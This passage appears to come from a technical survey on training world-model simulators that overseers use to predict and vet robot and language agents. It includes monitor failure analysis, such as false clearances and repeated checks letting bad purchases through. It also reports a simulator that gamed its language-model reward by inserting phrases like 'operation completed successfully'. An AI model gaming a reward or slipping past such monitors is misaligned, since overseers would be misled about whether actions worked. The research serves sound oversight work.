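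| Robot play, 6 hours | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.077 | 0.078 | 0.099 | 0.074 |
| Robot play, 30 hours | 0.071 | 0.064 | 0.073 | 0.072 | 0.094 | 0.076 |
| Robot play, 30 hours, with curriculum | 0.070 | 0.066 | 0.071 | 0.070 | 0.093 | 0.072 |

A simulator trained on 6 hours of robot play had 18% less error on missed grasps than one trained on 6 hours of demonstrations, but only 2% less on successful attempts. An overseer who tested the two simulators only on successful attempts would have judged them about equal.

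The test may slightly favour robot play, because 122 of the clips came from π0.5, the same kind of policy that collected the play data. But 97 clips came from people. The researchers don't give margins of error for these figures, so the smallest differences could be noise.

### More variety or more hours

The table includes results for both 6 and 30 hours of robot play, so it separates the effect of the kind of data from the effect of the amount. Averaged over the five kinds of failure, the error was 0.091 for demonstrations, 0.079 for 6 hours of robot play and 0.076 for 30 hours. About 80% of the improvement on failures came from switching from demonstrations to play, and the rest came from collecting five times as much play. For successes, the switch lowered the error by only 0.002, while the extra hours lowered it by 0.011.

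One likely reason is that extra hours of play mostly repeat common events. Yin and colleagues describe their data as dominated by very similar movements, with a long tail of rare ones. Their remedy, listed in the table as a curriculum, adds no recordings. It changes how often training uses each one, which in coverage theory means changing the data's frequencies. They sorted the recordings into five groups by how different the images looked from successful demonstrations. The two most unusual groups supplied 10% of the training examples at first and 50% by the end. This lowered the errors on slides, slips and collisions a little further, but not on missed grasps.

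The benefit of more variety also levels off. In another experiment, the researchers added progressively more objects to the simulators' training data and tested the simulators on fruit and blocks that were not in it. The error on fruit fell from 0.099 with no added objects to 0.071 with all of them, but the first third of the added objects provided about 70% of that improvement. For blocks, the first third provided nearly 80%.

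### Why human play gave the worst policy evaluations

Image error is only a rough guide to whether a simulator gets the outcome right. If a generated image shows the globe hanging from the gripper and the real one shows it still on the table, the two may differ in only a small part of the picture. Yin and colleagues therefore also compared predicted and real success rates for 18 policies they had trained on demonstrations of varying quantity and quality. Each policy made 20 attempts on the real robot and 50 in each simulator.

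For the simulator trained on robot play, the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.88. That is close to the best to be expected from so few attempts. If the policies' true success rates averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, even a perfect simulator would have a correlation of only about 0.91. All the play data came from one policy, so this is good evidence that data from one sufficiently varied policy can support predictions about others, though those others were all attempting the same sorts of task in the same laboratory.

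The simulator trained on human play did worst and often produced blurry video. This is surprising, since it had lower image errors than the demonstration-trained simulator on every kind of failure. Yin and colleagues suggest that diversity could hurt performance when it doesn't match the policies' behaviour. People playing with a robot make movements that no trained policy would make.

Coverage theory explains part of this. If 60% of the recordings contain behaviour that none of the target agents produce, the remaining 40% have to cover everything the targets do, so the concentrability coefficient is 2.5 times what it would be without those recordings. Irregular human movements may also be harder to predict, which would raise the simulator's average error.

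The two tests may also disagree because the clip test uses fixed commands, while in policy evaluation the policy chooses each command after receiving the simulator's latest images. A blurry image can then cause a strange command, which leads to an even worse image. An overseer who wants to know what an agent would do in the simulator should therefore test the simulator with the agent in control, as well as by replaying recorded commands.

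This is one comparison on one robot, and no experiment isolated the mismatch as the cause. The difference between human and robot play in policy evaluation may also be partly due to the amount of data, because the full robot-play dataset was five times as large. Still, the result is a reason not to treat variety as valuable in itself.

Yin and colleagues also trained policies inside the simulators. Training in the robot-play simulator raised real success rates by up to 65%. Policies trained in the demonstration simulator improved less and sometimes got worse in reality, because they learned behaviour that the simulator wrongly counted as successful. Long training could cause similar problems even when the simulator's errors were small, so the researchers recommend using real attempts to decide when to stop early. Better data therefore doesn't remove the need to exclude agents trained in the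 simulator from the vase specification.

### Natural failures and staged failures

1X had more direct experience with staged failures. Its simulator predicts video and whether the robot's attempt will succeed. The company considered training it on data from people steering the robot, undirected play, videos of humans, and rollouts of robot policies acting on their own. It found that policy rollouts mattered most, and that the failures among them were critical. Operators' staged failures had obvious biases and did not help the simulator recognise the difficult failures of real policies.

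A person asked to miss a cup will probably miss by a wide margin, while a trained policy is more likely to miss by a few millimetres or grip the cup so weakly that it later slips out. A simulator needs to tell success from failure in cases like the policy's. 1X gives no figures for this comparison, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, but it fits the result for human play.

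1X reports that its simulator, when trained on data from only a shelf-stacking task, predicted success or failure on new attempts at that task with 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Adding nearly seven times as much data from another pick-and-place task raised the accuracy to 71%. 1X calculates that a simulator with 70% accuracy can pick the better of two policies 90% of the time if their real success rates differ by 15%, because the errors average out over many attempts. They don't average out for a monitor that judges one attempt at a time. If its simulator is 71% accurate and errs equally often on successes and failures, the monitor would clear 29% of the attempts that were going to fail.

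### Rollouts from earlier versions of a policy

Saved versions of a policy are a convenient source of natural failures, since training produces them anyway. *Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025) uses them to train a simulator. When the robot reaches an unfamiliar state, the simulator predicts where the policy's next movements would lead, and the method adjusts those movements to bring the robot back towards states in the demonstrations.

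The researchers saved the policy at regular intervals during training, ran each saved version for about 30 complete attempts, and kept every attempt, including failures. They compared these attempts with data made by adding random noise, with a probability of 30%, either to the demonstrations or to the actions of a trained policy starting from random positions. The table shows how often the robot succeeded in two simulated tasks.

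| Method | Transport | Tool-Hang |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| With simulator, noisy demonstrations | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| With simulator, noisy policy | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| With simulator, rollouts of saved versions | 0.85 | 0.39 |

Noise produced only about a fifth to a third of the improvement that the rollouts did. Random disturbances tend to cancel out, whereas an undertrained policy makes the same kind of mistake for many steps and reaches new states. The study measured task success rather than prediction error, so it is indirect evidence about the simulator's accuracy.

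The same experiment shows that data that harms a policy can still improve a simulator. When Sun and Song trained the policy on the rollouts together with the demonstrations, its success in Transport fell from 0.68 to 0.60. When they used the rollouts to train the simulator instead, the policy's success rose to 0.85. In Tool-Hang, the benefit of more rollouts levelled off at around 300.

*Beyond Validation Loss* helps explain which saved versions are most useful. It measures variety with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts from the same starting position succeeds. As training continues, success on single attempts often holds steady or improves while pass@k for large k declines, because the policy becomes more reliable from easy positions but loses its occasional successes from hard ones.

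For example, suppose there are two starting positions. An early version succeeds half the time from each, while the final version always succeeds from one and never from the other. Both succeed in 50% of single attempts. With ten attempts per position, the early version almost always succeeds at least once from both, but the final version still succeeds from only one. The early version's recordings are also much more informative for a simulator, because they contain successes and failures from the same position and so show which movements mattered. A simulator trained on the final version's recordings could learn that the starting position alone decides the outcome.

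The researchers choose the version without running the robot. At each step of some demonstrations kept out of training, they sample many actions from the policy and measure how far each one is from what the person did. The lower half of these errors indicates whether good actions are still within the policy's range, and the upper half indicates how reliable it is. They scale both scores from 0 for the best version in the training run to 1 for the worst, and pick the version whose worse score is lowest. On a threading task, this chose the version from epoch 350 out of 800. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

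The earlier comparison of simulators trained on 200 demonstrations and 1,000 rollouts used versions chosen in this way. Two steps ahead, the prediction errors were:

| Task | Rollouts from the earlier version | Rollouts from the final version |
|---|---|---|
| Threading | 0.1033 | 0.1059 |
| Mug clean-up | 0.1275 | 0.1291 |

These are reductions of only 2.5% and 1.2%. The researchers kept failed rollouts in both datasets, so they compared two sources of failures and did not test what happens without any.

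The difference was larger on a real robot that had to push a T-shaped block into place. The researchers trained two simulators, one on the demonstrations plus 200 rollouts from epoch 46, and the other on the demonstrations plus 200 rollouts from the final version at epoch 200. They tested both on rollouts from five versions between epochs 75 and 175, none of which had contributed training data. The simulator trained on the epoch 46 rollouts had about 22% less squared error in its images, both for the first four frames and for the next four.

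The earlier version also succeeded more often than the final one on this task, so its rollouts probably contained fewer failures, yet they produced the better simulator. Counting the failures in a dataset is therefore a poor substitute for checking how varied the attempts are.

### Random recordings and models that ignore commands

Random movements can still be useful alongside demonstrations. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Learning Robust Visuomotor Policies via Dynamics Alignment*, trained a simulator on demonstrations and a similar amount of random movement for three tasks on a real robot. They compared it with UVA, an existing model that predicts video and actions, which they trained on the demonstrations alone. The measure is PSNR, in decibels. Higher is better, and a gain of 3 decibels means roughly half the squared error.

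| Model | Expert recordings | Random recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on expert and random data | 24.9 | 22.8 |
| UVA, trained on expert data | 25.7 | 19.1 |

UVA was 0.8 decibels better on expert behaviour but 3.7 decibels worse on random behaviour, where its squared error was more than twice as large. For an overseer, the other model's advantage on unusual behaviour seems to outweigh its slightly worse results on expert behaviour. But the two models also differ in design and training, so the random data may not account for the whole difference.

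In a separate simulated experiment, Lee and colleagues tested whether their model used the actions it was given. They compared its PSNR when it received the true action with its average PSNR when it received ten random ones. After training on 500 demonstrations, its PSNR was 6.3 decibels higher with the true action. A video model without action input showed no difference, but its ordinary PSNR was higher than that of the model that used actions. Nam and colleagues explained that a model can predict expert behaviour well without using the action. An overseer who chose between these two models by image quality alone would therefore pick the one without action input.

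A large advantage shows only that the commands change the prediction. Checking whether the predictions for unusual commands are right requires real recordings of those commands.

### Which failures to record, and how many

None of these studies varied the share of failures while keeping everything else the same. 1X trained on equal numbers of successes and failures when it studied the effect of more data, but it reports no results for other ratios. Coverage theory gives a starting point for choosing one. Suppose the target agents have failure rates from 5% to 70%. The highest success rate is then 0.95 and the highest failure rate is 0.70, which add up to 1.65. The best dataset contains 0.70/1.65, or 42%, failures, and no target's coverage coefficient is above 1.65. If 2% of the demonstrations were failures instead, the coefficient for the weakest agent would be 35.

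That calculation wrongly treats all failures as alike. A thousand missed grasps contain no information about what happens when the gripper clips the vase, so the overseer should set a separate target for each kind of failure that matters. Starting many attempts from the same positions also helps, because successes and failures then differ in the movements and not just in the scene.

The best source for most of these failures is probably the policies' own attempts, both from versions saved throughout training and from capable policies given unusual instructions. Demonstrations are still worth including because they show the later stages of a task, which weak policies seldom reach. Staged failures are a poor substitute when the target is a policy that fails by accident. They might be more useful when the target is an agent trained to do damage, because its collisions could look more like a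 person's deliberate ones than a clumsy policy's. However, none of these studies tested such an agent.

For the vase task, this suggests a better way to represent careless agents than having someone steer the arm by hand, which the specification allowed. The overseer should train several policies to move the globe quickly with no penalty for touching the vase, record what they hit, and use hand-steered collisions only for angles and speeds those policies never produce.

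## Simulators for language agents: one source agent or several

A language agent is a language model that acts by writing commands, such as a line for a computer terminal or the name of a button to click. Recording one is much cheaper than recording a robot, and switching to a different agent mostly means changing settings. A developer can therefore train a simulator on thousands of recordings of one capable agent, or on fewer from each of several agents. In a direct comparison, the simulator trained on several agents predicted unfamiliar agents' success rates more accurately, but it predicted success too often.

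### Learning to write the environment's replies

Many test environments for language agents consist entirely of text. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the command "take pillow 1 from bed 1" returns a message that the agent has picked up the pillow, but "pick up pillow 1" returns "Nothing happens" because the program doesn't accept that wording.

To train a simulator, a developer turns each recording into a dialogue in which commands and replies alternate, and a pretrained language model learns to write the replies. Let z₁ to z_K be the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the real reply, and let c be the dialogue so far, including the latest command. Training makes this sum small:

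$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_\theta(z_k\mid c,z_1,\dots,z_{k-1}).$$

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) lists expert models, the base model itself and random explorers as possible sources of recordings. The choice matters for the same reason as in robotics. If the recorded agent always words its commands correctly, the simulator never has to write "Nothing happens" in training, and it may learn that every sensible command works.

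Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, trained simulators for five environments: ALFWorld; SciWorld, where agents do experiments such as measuring the melting point of tin; TextWorld, a text adventure; WebShop, an imitation online shop; and StableToolBench, which imitates web services answering single requests. All the trajectories for the first four came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. There were 70,000 for WebShop and 40,000 for each of the other three, including failed attempts.

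The simulator built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, reproduced the next reply exactly 99.9% of the time in ALFWorld and 98.6% in SciWorld. Accuracy was lower in WebShop (79%), TextWorld (71%) and StableToolBench (49%), where replies vary much more. More data stopped helping at about 20,000 trajectories in the three game-like environments, but accuracy in StableToolBench was still improving at 160,000 examples. Even at 98.6% accuracy, about one in three 30-step rollouts would contain at least one wrong reply if errors are independent.

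In ALFWorld homes with unfamiliar rooms or layouts, the simulator predicted that seven agents would succeed 54% of the time on average, close to their actual rate of 57%. However, the simulator receives a full description of the starting state, including what is inside closed cupboards.

### The consistency ratio

To test whole rollouts, Li and colleagues measured three success rates for each agent:

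- Real: the agent works in the real environment.
- Predicted: the agent works in the simulator, which also predicts whether the task is complete.
- Replayed: the researchers take the commands that the agent gave in the simulator and enter them in the real environment.

The consistency ratio is

$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{\text{replayed success rate}}{\text{real success rate}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means commands chosen inside the simulator work as often as commands chosen in the real environment. The ratio can exceed 1 if the agent happens to do better in the simulator.

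The average ratio for the seven agents was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop. The WebShop simulator has to invent search results. When it started from real ones, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The weakest agent, GPT-4o-mini, had ratios of 0.70 in SciWorld, 0.71 in TextWorld and 0.16 in WebShop. Li and colleagues say this is because weak agents take actions unrelated to the task and end up in situations that are rare in GPT-4o's recordings. But GPT-5, a strong agent, also had a ratio of only 0.61 in WebShop.

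The ratio leaves out the predicted success rate, which is the number an overseer would see. In TextWorld, the simulator predicted that GPT-4o-mini would succeed in 100% of its attempts, and in the real game it succeeded in 97%. But when the researchers replayed the commands from the simulator, only 69% of the attempts succeeded, so the simulator had been wrong about almost a third of them. One probable reason is that the TextWorld simulator doesn't receive the full starting state, so it has to guess what is in rooms the agent hasn't entered.

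### Four source agents instead of one

Li and colleagues then trained two simulators for SciWorld on equal amounts of data. One learned from 4,000 GPT-4o trajectories, and the other from 1,000 trajectories from each of GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. The table shows the results for four agents that contributed to neither dataset, with success rates in percent.

| Agent | Real | Predicted, one source | Replayed, one source | CR, one source | Predicted, four sources | Replayed, four sources | CR, four sources |
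|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.6 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 0.49 | 13.4 | 10.3 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 36.8 | 32.3 | 39.0 | 1.06 | 51.3 | 42.6 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.4 | 28.7 | 36.4 | 0.84 | 52.3 | 36.4 | 0.84 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 56.0 | 36.9 | 51.8 | 0.92 | 56.9 | 45.6 | 0.82 |
| Average | 37.2 | 25.9 | 33.3 | 0.83 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 0.91 |

Li and colleagues conclude that diverse behaviour is crucial for generalisation. The average ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.91, but GPT-4o-mini accounts for the whole increase, because GPT-4-turbo's gain and Gemini-2.5-flash's loss cancel out. GPT-4o-mini succeeds so rarely that about eight more successes in 200 games raised its ratio from 0.49 to 0.81. Across all four agents, the replayed success rate hardly changed.

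The agents that supplied the mixed data didn't benefit by this measure either. Their average ratio fell from 0.81 to 0.79. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio fell from 0.87 to 0.75, even though the second simulator was trained on 1,000 of that agent's trajectories and the first on none.

### What an evaluator would have read

The case for mixed data is stronger if we compare the predicted success rates with the real ones. The first simulator underestimated the success rate of every unseen agent, by 11.3 percentage points on average. The second overestimated it for every unseen agent, by 6.3 points on average, so mixed data cut the average error by almost half.

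Suppose an overseer approves any agent that the simulator predicts will complete at least half of its tasks. With the first simulator, the overseer rejects all four agents, and the only mistake is rejecting Gemini-2.5-flash. With the second, the overseer approves GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-flash, although the first two really complete only 37% and 43% of their tasks. The second simulator is more accurate, but it leads to two false clearances instead of one false alarm. If a false clearance is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the vase example, the second simulator's mistakes are 100 times as bad in total.

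Subtracting 6.3 points from each prediction would correct all three approvals. But the overseer could only calculate that correction by running similar agents in the real environment, and the individual overestimates ranged from 0.8 to 14.5 points.

The replayed commands show a similar pattern for single attempts. The simulator trained on mixed data predicted success in 43.5% of attempts, but only 33.7% succeeded when replayed. So at least a fifth of its predicted successes were false (at least 30% for GPT-4.1). The simulator trained only on GPT-4o often made the opposite error, predicting failure for commands that worked.

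The mixed data may have made the simulator optimistic because they contained more successes. In the test games, GPT-4o succeeded 35% of the time and the four source agents averaged 48%. If success rates were similar in the training games, the second simulator's recordings were both more varied and more often successful, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. A better comparison would keep the share of successes the same in both datasets.

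### How far the result carries

Results from other simulators in the same paper suggest that the data alone may not explain the change of direction. The main SciWorld simulator, trained on 40,000 GPT-4o trajectories, predicted an average of 36.8% for the same four agents, almost exactly the real figure, but it overestimated GPT-4-turbo by 13 points and underestimated Gemini-2.5-flash by 17. A simulator trained on the same trajectories but built on a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, overestimated Gemini-2.5-flash by 2 points. Changing the base model therefore moved that prediction by 18 points.

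The samples are also small. With 200 test games, a success rate near 40% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a margin of nearly 10. The overestimate for GPT-4-turbo exceeds that second margin, but the one for GPT-4.1 doesn't.

SciWorld is also an easy case in some ways, because its simulator receives the full starting state and nothing important happens unless the agent acts. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers settings where other people act as well, including the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players move at once. A fine-tuned model predicted the whole next board correctly 65% of the time when given every player's orders, but only 21% of the time when given one player's. Without the other players' orders, models also overestimated how often plans would succeed.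 If an agent shares its environment with others, the recordings therefore need to cover their behaviour as well as its own.

### Checking a purchase before making it

Li and colleagues also used the WebShop simulator to check purchases before an agent made them. A purchase ends the episode and can't be undone. If the simulator predicts success, the agent buys the product. Otherwise, it keeps shopping. The researchers varied the maximum number of checks. The table gives real success rates, in percent, for four of the seven agents.

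| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 32.4 | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 29.4 | 25.6 |
| GPT-5 | 51.0 | 53.3 | 53.8 | 53.3 | 51.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 25.0 | 31.0 | 29.5 | 28.0 | 27.5 |

All seven agents did better with checks than without, even though this simulator was poor at long rollouts. A check starts from the agent's real history and simulates only one step, so errors can't build up over successive steps.

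More checks did not always help, and four of the seven agents did best with a limit of two or four checks. The paper attributes this to repeated checks changing the agent's history and therefore its behaviour, which moves it away from the situations the simulator was trained on. False alarms could also lead an agent that has found the right product to buy something worse. Some of the decline may be due to chance. GPT-4-turbo's fall from 33.3% to 25.6% is within the margin of error, although its initial gain is not.

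Repeated checks also give a bad action more chances to get through. If the simulator has a 20% chance of wrongly approving each bad purchase, independently each time, an agent that proposes ten bad purchases in a row has an 89% chance of getting at least one approved. Success rates don't show how often this happened, because a wrong purchase and no purchase both count as failures.

### Varying how one agent behaves

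A developer with only one agent can still vary its behaviour. Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *How To Train Your World Model*, had an agent explore on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its steps and pursue its task on the rest. They then trained simulators on the recordings. To test each simulator, they had an agent propose five actions, used the simulator to predict the result of each, and had the agent take the action with the best predicted result.

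In all four environments, the agent earned the least reward with simulators built from either no exploration or only exploration. Fine-tuned simulators did best with 75% exploration. Simulators that look up similar past examples did best with 50%, perhaps because random exploration fills the lookup with irrelevant cases. This agrees with the DreamerV3 experiments, in which a mixture of task reward and exploration worked best on hard tasks. But Ashok and colleagues measured the planning agent's reward, and found that the simulator with the most accurate text didn't always help the agent most. The best share of exploration for predicting unfamiliar agents could therefore be different.

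Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, trained simulators on recordings from one or three language models and used them to rank agents that had contributed no data. Most of these agents were versions of the same agent with different amounts of random action. The average rank correlation with real performance was 0.82. Three-model datasets gave correlations of 0.80 and 0.90, and one-model datasets gave 0.67 to 0.90, but the correlations came from different tasks and most were based on only five agents. Liu and colleagues state that they did not test the effect of diversity in the source agents, and that a correct ranking doesn't mean the predicted values are accurate.

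### What large simulators learn from

The largest simulators use far more varied sources, but their developers remove some of the behaviour that an overseer needs. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a simulator trained on more than 10 million trajectories in seven areas, including web search, computer terminals, software engineering and Android phones. The trajectories came from agents carrying out automatically generated tasks, from public records such as terminal sessions, and from the company's own earlier agents. The public records contributed unusual command sequences and rare errors. Only data from the company's own agents was used in the later training stages, where the simulator learned to reason about its predictions and was then rewarded for good ones.

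The team also filtered the data, cutting exchanges in which an agent wrote a malformed command, got an error and tried again. For phones, browsers and desktops, it removed steps that changed nothing on the screen, so that the simulator wouldn't learn to copy the previous screen whatever the agent did. Removing these steps is reasonable when they failed because of a slow network. But weak agents make many malformed and useless attempts, and a simulator trained on few examples of them may predict that a useless click changes the screen.

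A language model scored most of the predicted replies to set the reward, and the simulator learned to raise its scores by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". An overseer could easily take such a reply as evidence that the action had worked. The team countered this by basing part of the reward on programs that check replies and tightening the scoring rules.

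The finished simulator scored 58.7 out of 100 on the team's own benchmark, compared with 54.7 before this training and 58.3 for GPT-5.4. The benchmark's recordings all come from five strong agents, and the recordings for text environments come only from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the simulator would work well with careless or less capable agents.

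An earlier simulator from the same company used much more random behaviour. For *WebWorld*, Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026) collected 293,000 trajectories from programs that clicked and typed at random on websites, 38,000 from agents that explored with their own goals, and 94,000 from agents with set tasks. They kept only the successful attempts at set tasks. The random programs took only 3 to 10 steps per website, so they would rarely reach the last page of a booking form, for example. Most examples of mistakes late in a task must therefore come from the 38,000 exploration runs, the smallest of the three groups.

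### Learning from failed runs

Some developers treat failures as the most useful part of the data. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, trained a model to warn an agent about upcoming pitfalls instead of predicting the next reply. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 three times on each training task and kept both successes and failures. Another language model compared a failed run with a successful run of the same task, found the step where the failed run went wrong, and wrote a warning for it. If all three runs failed, the researchers reran the agent with hints to get a successful run to compare. The pitfall model then learned to give warnings at the steps where runs went wrong and to output "pass" everywhere else.

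On ScienceWorld, the same environment as SciWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 54.6% of the time alone and 58.5% with predictions of the next reply. Warnings from the pitfall model raised the success rate to 71.4%, and further training that rewarded the pitfall model when the agent succeeded raised it to 78.9%. In WebArena-Lite, a set of web tasks, the rate rose from 72.7% to 80.4%.

The balance of the training data strongly affected how often the model gave warnings. Most recorded steps contain no pitfall, and a model trained on the original proportions intervened at only 3.2% of steps in ScienceWorld. A model trained on equal numbers of warnings and passes intervened at 26.4%, and the agent's success rate was 72.3% instead of 67.2%. Keeping failures in the data may therefore not be enough if they are so rare that the model learns to rarely warn.

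Although all the training runs came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the warnings also improved the success rates of GLM 5, Kimi K2.5 and two other Claude models. One source agent can evidently reveal pitfalls that others share, at least among capable agents. But a careless agent may fail in ways that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. An agent can also ignore a bad warning, whereas an overseer who relies on "pass" to approve an action has no similar protection against a wrong "pass". The success rates don't measure how many real pitfalls the simulator missed, so an overseer can't use them to estimate how often "pass" would be wrong.

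## Collecting the behaviour that is missing

Most of the recordings described so far came from agents that a developer already had. They rarely cover every agent in a specification like the one for the vase task, so somebody has to collect more, and real attempts take time. In *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026), a robot needed 45 to 75 minutes to carry out 250 short skills, mostly because of the time spent moving and resetting the scene. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would take 30 to 50 hours, so it matters which attempts the collector chooses.

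### Drawing half the data from the current policy

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start with a fixed dataset. A model learns from the recordings, a planner finds the policy with the lowest predicted cost, and that policy then acts in the real world. Let J be a policy's real total cost, π̂ the planner's policy and π′ any other policy. If the planner works perfectly, then

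$$J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi')+\frac{C^{\hat\pi}+C^{\pi'}}{2}\cdot\frac{\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon.$$

Here R is the range of costs for one step, ε is the model's average L1 error on the recordings, and the two C's are the policies' concentrability coefficients.

Every method depends on the coefficient of π′, because a planner can't match behaviour that the recordings hardly contain. The main weakness of a fixed dataset is its dependence on the coefficient of π̂. Nobody knows which situations π̂ will reach until the model has been trained, and planners tend to favour actions whose results the model overestimates.

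Suppose the vase recordings come only from experts, and the planner's policy behaves like the reckless agent, with a coefficient of 30. The comparison policy is the new expert, with a coefficient of 2. With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and ε = 0.001, the planner's policy could do 1.44 worse than the new expert on a scale from 0 to 10.

For this reason, uniform data is often the safest choice for a fixed dataset. If there are n combinations of state and action and each makes up 1/n of the data, no policy can have a coefficient above n. Any other distribution gives some combination a smaller share, and a policy that spends all its time on that combination has a coefficient above n. But n can be enormous. Uniform sampling also usually requires putting the system directly into any state, such as one where the arm is moving at full speed a centimetre from the vase.

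Ross and Bagnell's alternative is a loop, which extends an earlier method for imitation learning called DAgger:

1. Choose an exploration distribution, such as the states and actions of an expert.
2. Fit a model and let the planner find the best policy in it.
3. Record new steps in the real system, half from the exploration distribution and half from the current policy.
4. Add them to all the earlier data, refit the model and repeat.

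The best policy found during the loop satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi')+C^{\pi'}\,\frac{\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar\varepsilon,$$

where ε̄ is the average, over all rounds, of the current model's error on that round's data. The coefficient of π̂ has disappeared because the loop records the policies it produces. In the vase example, the possible extra cost falls from 1.44 to 0.18, if the average error is the same.

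The even split is important because if exploration data were only a small part of the dataset, the best-fitting model could fit the current policy's own steps well and the exploration data poorly. The loop could then settle on a mediocre policy and never detect that the expert's route was better.

The experiments used a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. It had to hover, with and without a delay in the controls, and fly in a circle with its nose pointing inwards. The exploration distributions came from small disturbances around the desired path, an expert controller, and the same controller with noise. The loop did better than a fixed dataset in every case and eventually did well with all three distributions. In each hovering task, a fixed dataset did well with only one of them. An older method that used the expert only in the first round improved at first, then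 levelled off.

### When the policy belongs to someone else

An overseer can run the same loop with the agent under oversight in place of the planner's policy. If half of the data come from that agent, the agent's concentrability coefficient is at most 2. But to collect those data, the overseer must let the agent act in the real world. This makes sense for an agent already working under close supervision, but much less sense for one that might be dangerous.

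The loop also loses its ability to correct itself. In the original version, the planner tends to go where the model is too optimistic, and the next round records what actually happens there. An agent from another developer has no such tendency, so errors outside its usual routes can remain after any number of rounds. The overseer can restore this search by training some policies inside the simulator, then running them somewhere safe outside it and recording what they do. Recordings of the walking policies that fell in every one of Singh's tests would have been excellent data.

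Part of the guarantee carries over. The error ε̄ measures each model on data it has not yet learned from, so it describes how well the simulator predicts each new version of an agent in advance. Ross and Bagnell use learning methods whose average error approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight, for any sequence of policies. Such methods exist for simple models, but ordinary neural network training has no such guarantee. The average error can also be low when the simulator predicts one version very badly. If the average L1 error over 100 versions is 0.01, the simulator could have an error of 1 on one version and predict the other 99 perfectly.

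Recording half of every round from the agent takes a lot of resources. When the agent changes slowly, the adaptive rule from the DreamerV3 experiments is a less demanding alternative. It added an average of 5.67% to the data.

### Going where the models disagree

An exploring agent can look for gaps without waiting for another agent to fall into them. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, call their version Plan2Explore. Alongside the simulator, they train five small models that each predict the features of the next image. The models start with different random parameters and get the data in a different order, so they tend to agree on familiar situations and disagree on unfamiliar ones. The reward for exploring is the variance of their predictions:

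$$D(s,a)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(\mu_k(s,a)-\bar\mu(s,a)\bigr)^2,$$

where K is the number of models, μ_k is the prediction of model k and μ̄ is the average prediction. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) had already used this kind of reward. Plan2Explore adds planning: it trains the exploring policy inside the simulator, so the policy can head for places where it expects disagreement instead of discovering them by accident. The policy then acts in the real environment, the new data go into the training set, and the cycle repeats.

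Disagreement between models helps to separate ignorance from noise. Suppose a nudge topples the vase half the time, and five models each predict the chance of a fall. Before anyone has recorded the nudge, they might predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, which gives a variance of 0.095. After hundreds of examples, they might predict 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. The variance falls to 0.00025, so the agent has little reason to try the nudge again. An agent rewarded for prediction error would keep trying it, because a prediction of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 whether or not the vase falls.

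In information theory, the same distinction is

$$\text{information gained}=\text{total uncertainty}-\text{uncertainty that remains when the dynamics are known}.$$

Sekar and colleagues show that the variance approximates the information gained if the noise has a fixed size.

The researchers tested Plan2Explore on 20 control tasks. They let each agent explore without any task reward, then trained policies for the tasks inside its simulator. The average score was 564 with Plan2Explore, 489 with a reward for prediction error and 342 with random actions. For comparison, an agent that received the task reward from the start scored 695. Random actions scored higher than Plan2Explore on four tasks, including all three that involved spinning or turning an object with a finger.

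In another experiment, closer to an overseer's problem, an agent collected data while learning to make a simulated cheetah run forward. Policies trained in the resulting simulator could run forward, but they ran backwards and flipped over about as badly as policies from a simulator trained on random data. Plan2Explore's simulator supported all of these skills. The scores measure how well the policies performed, not how accurately the simulators predicted behaviour, but they suggest that recordings of an agent pursuing one goal are a poor basis for predicting agents with other goals.

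Exploration by disagreement is a good choice when mistakes do little harm and the collector can retrain often. Yin and colleagues point out that on a physical robot, the drifting reward also complicates monitoring and safety. Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the models share, as on Cao and Bansal's slippery patch.

### Exploring for every possible reward

Unlike Plan2Explore, the method in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) comes with a guarantee. The method covers environments with a finite number of states S and actions A, and episodes of H steps.

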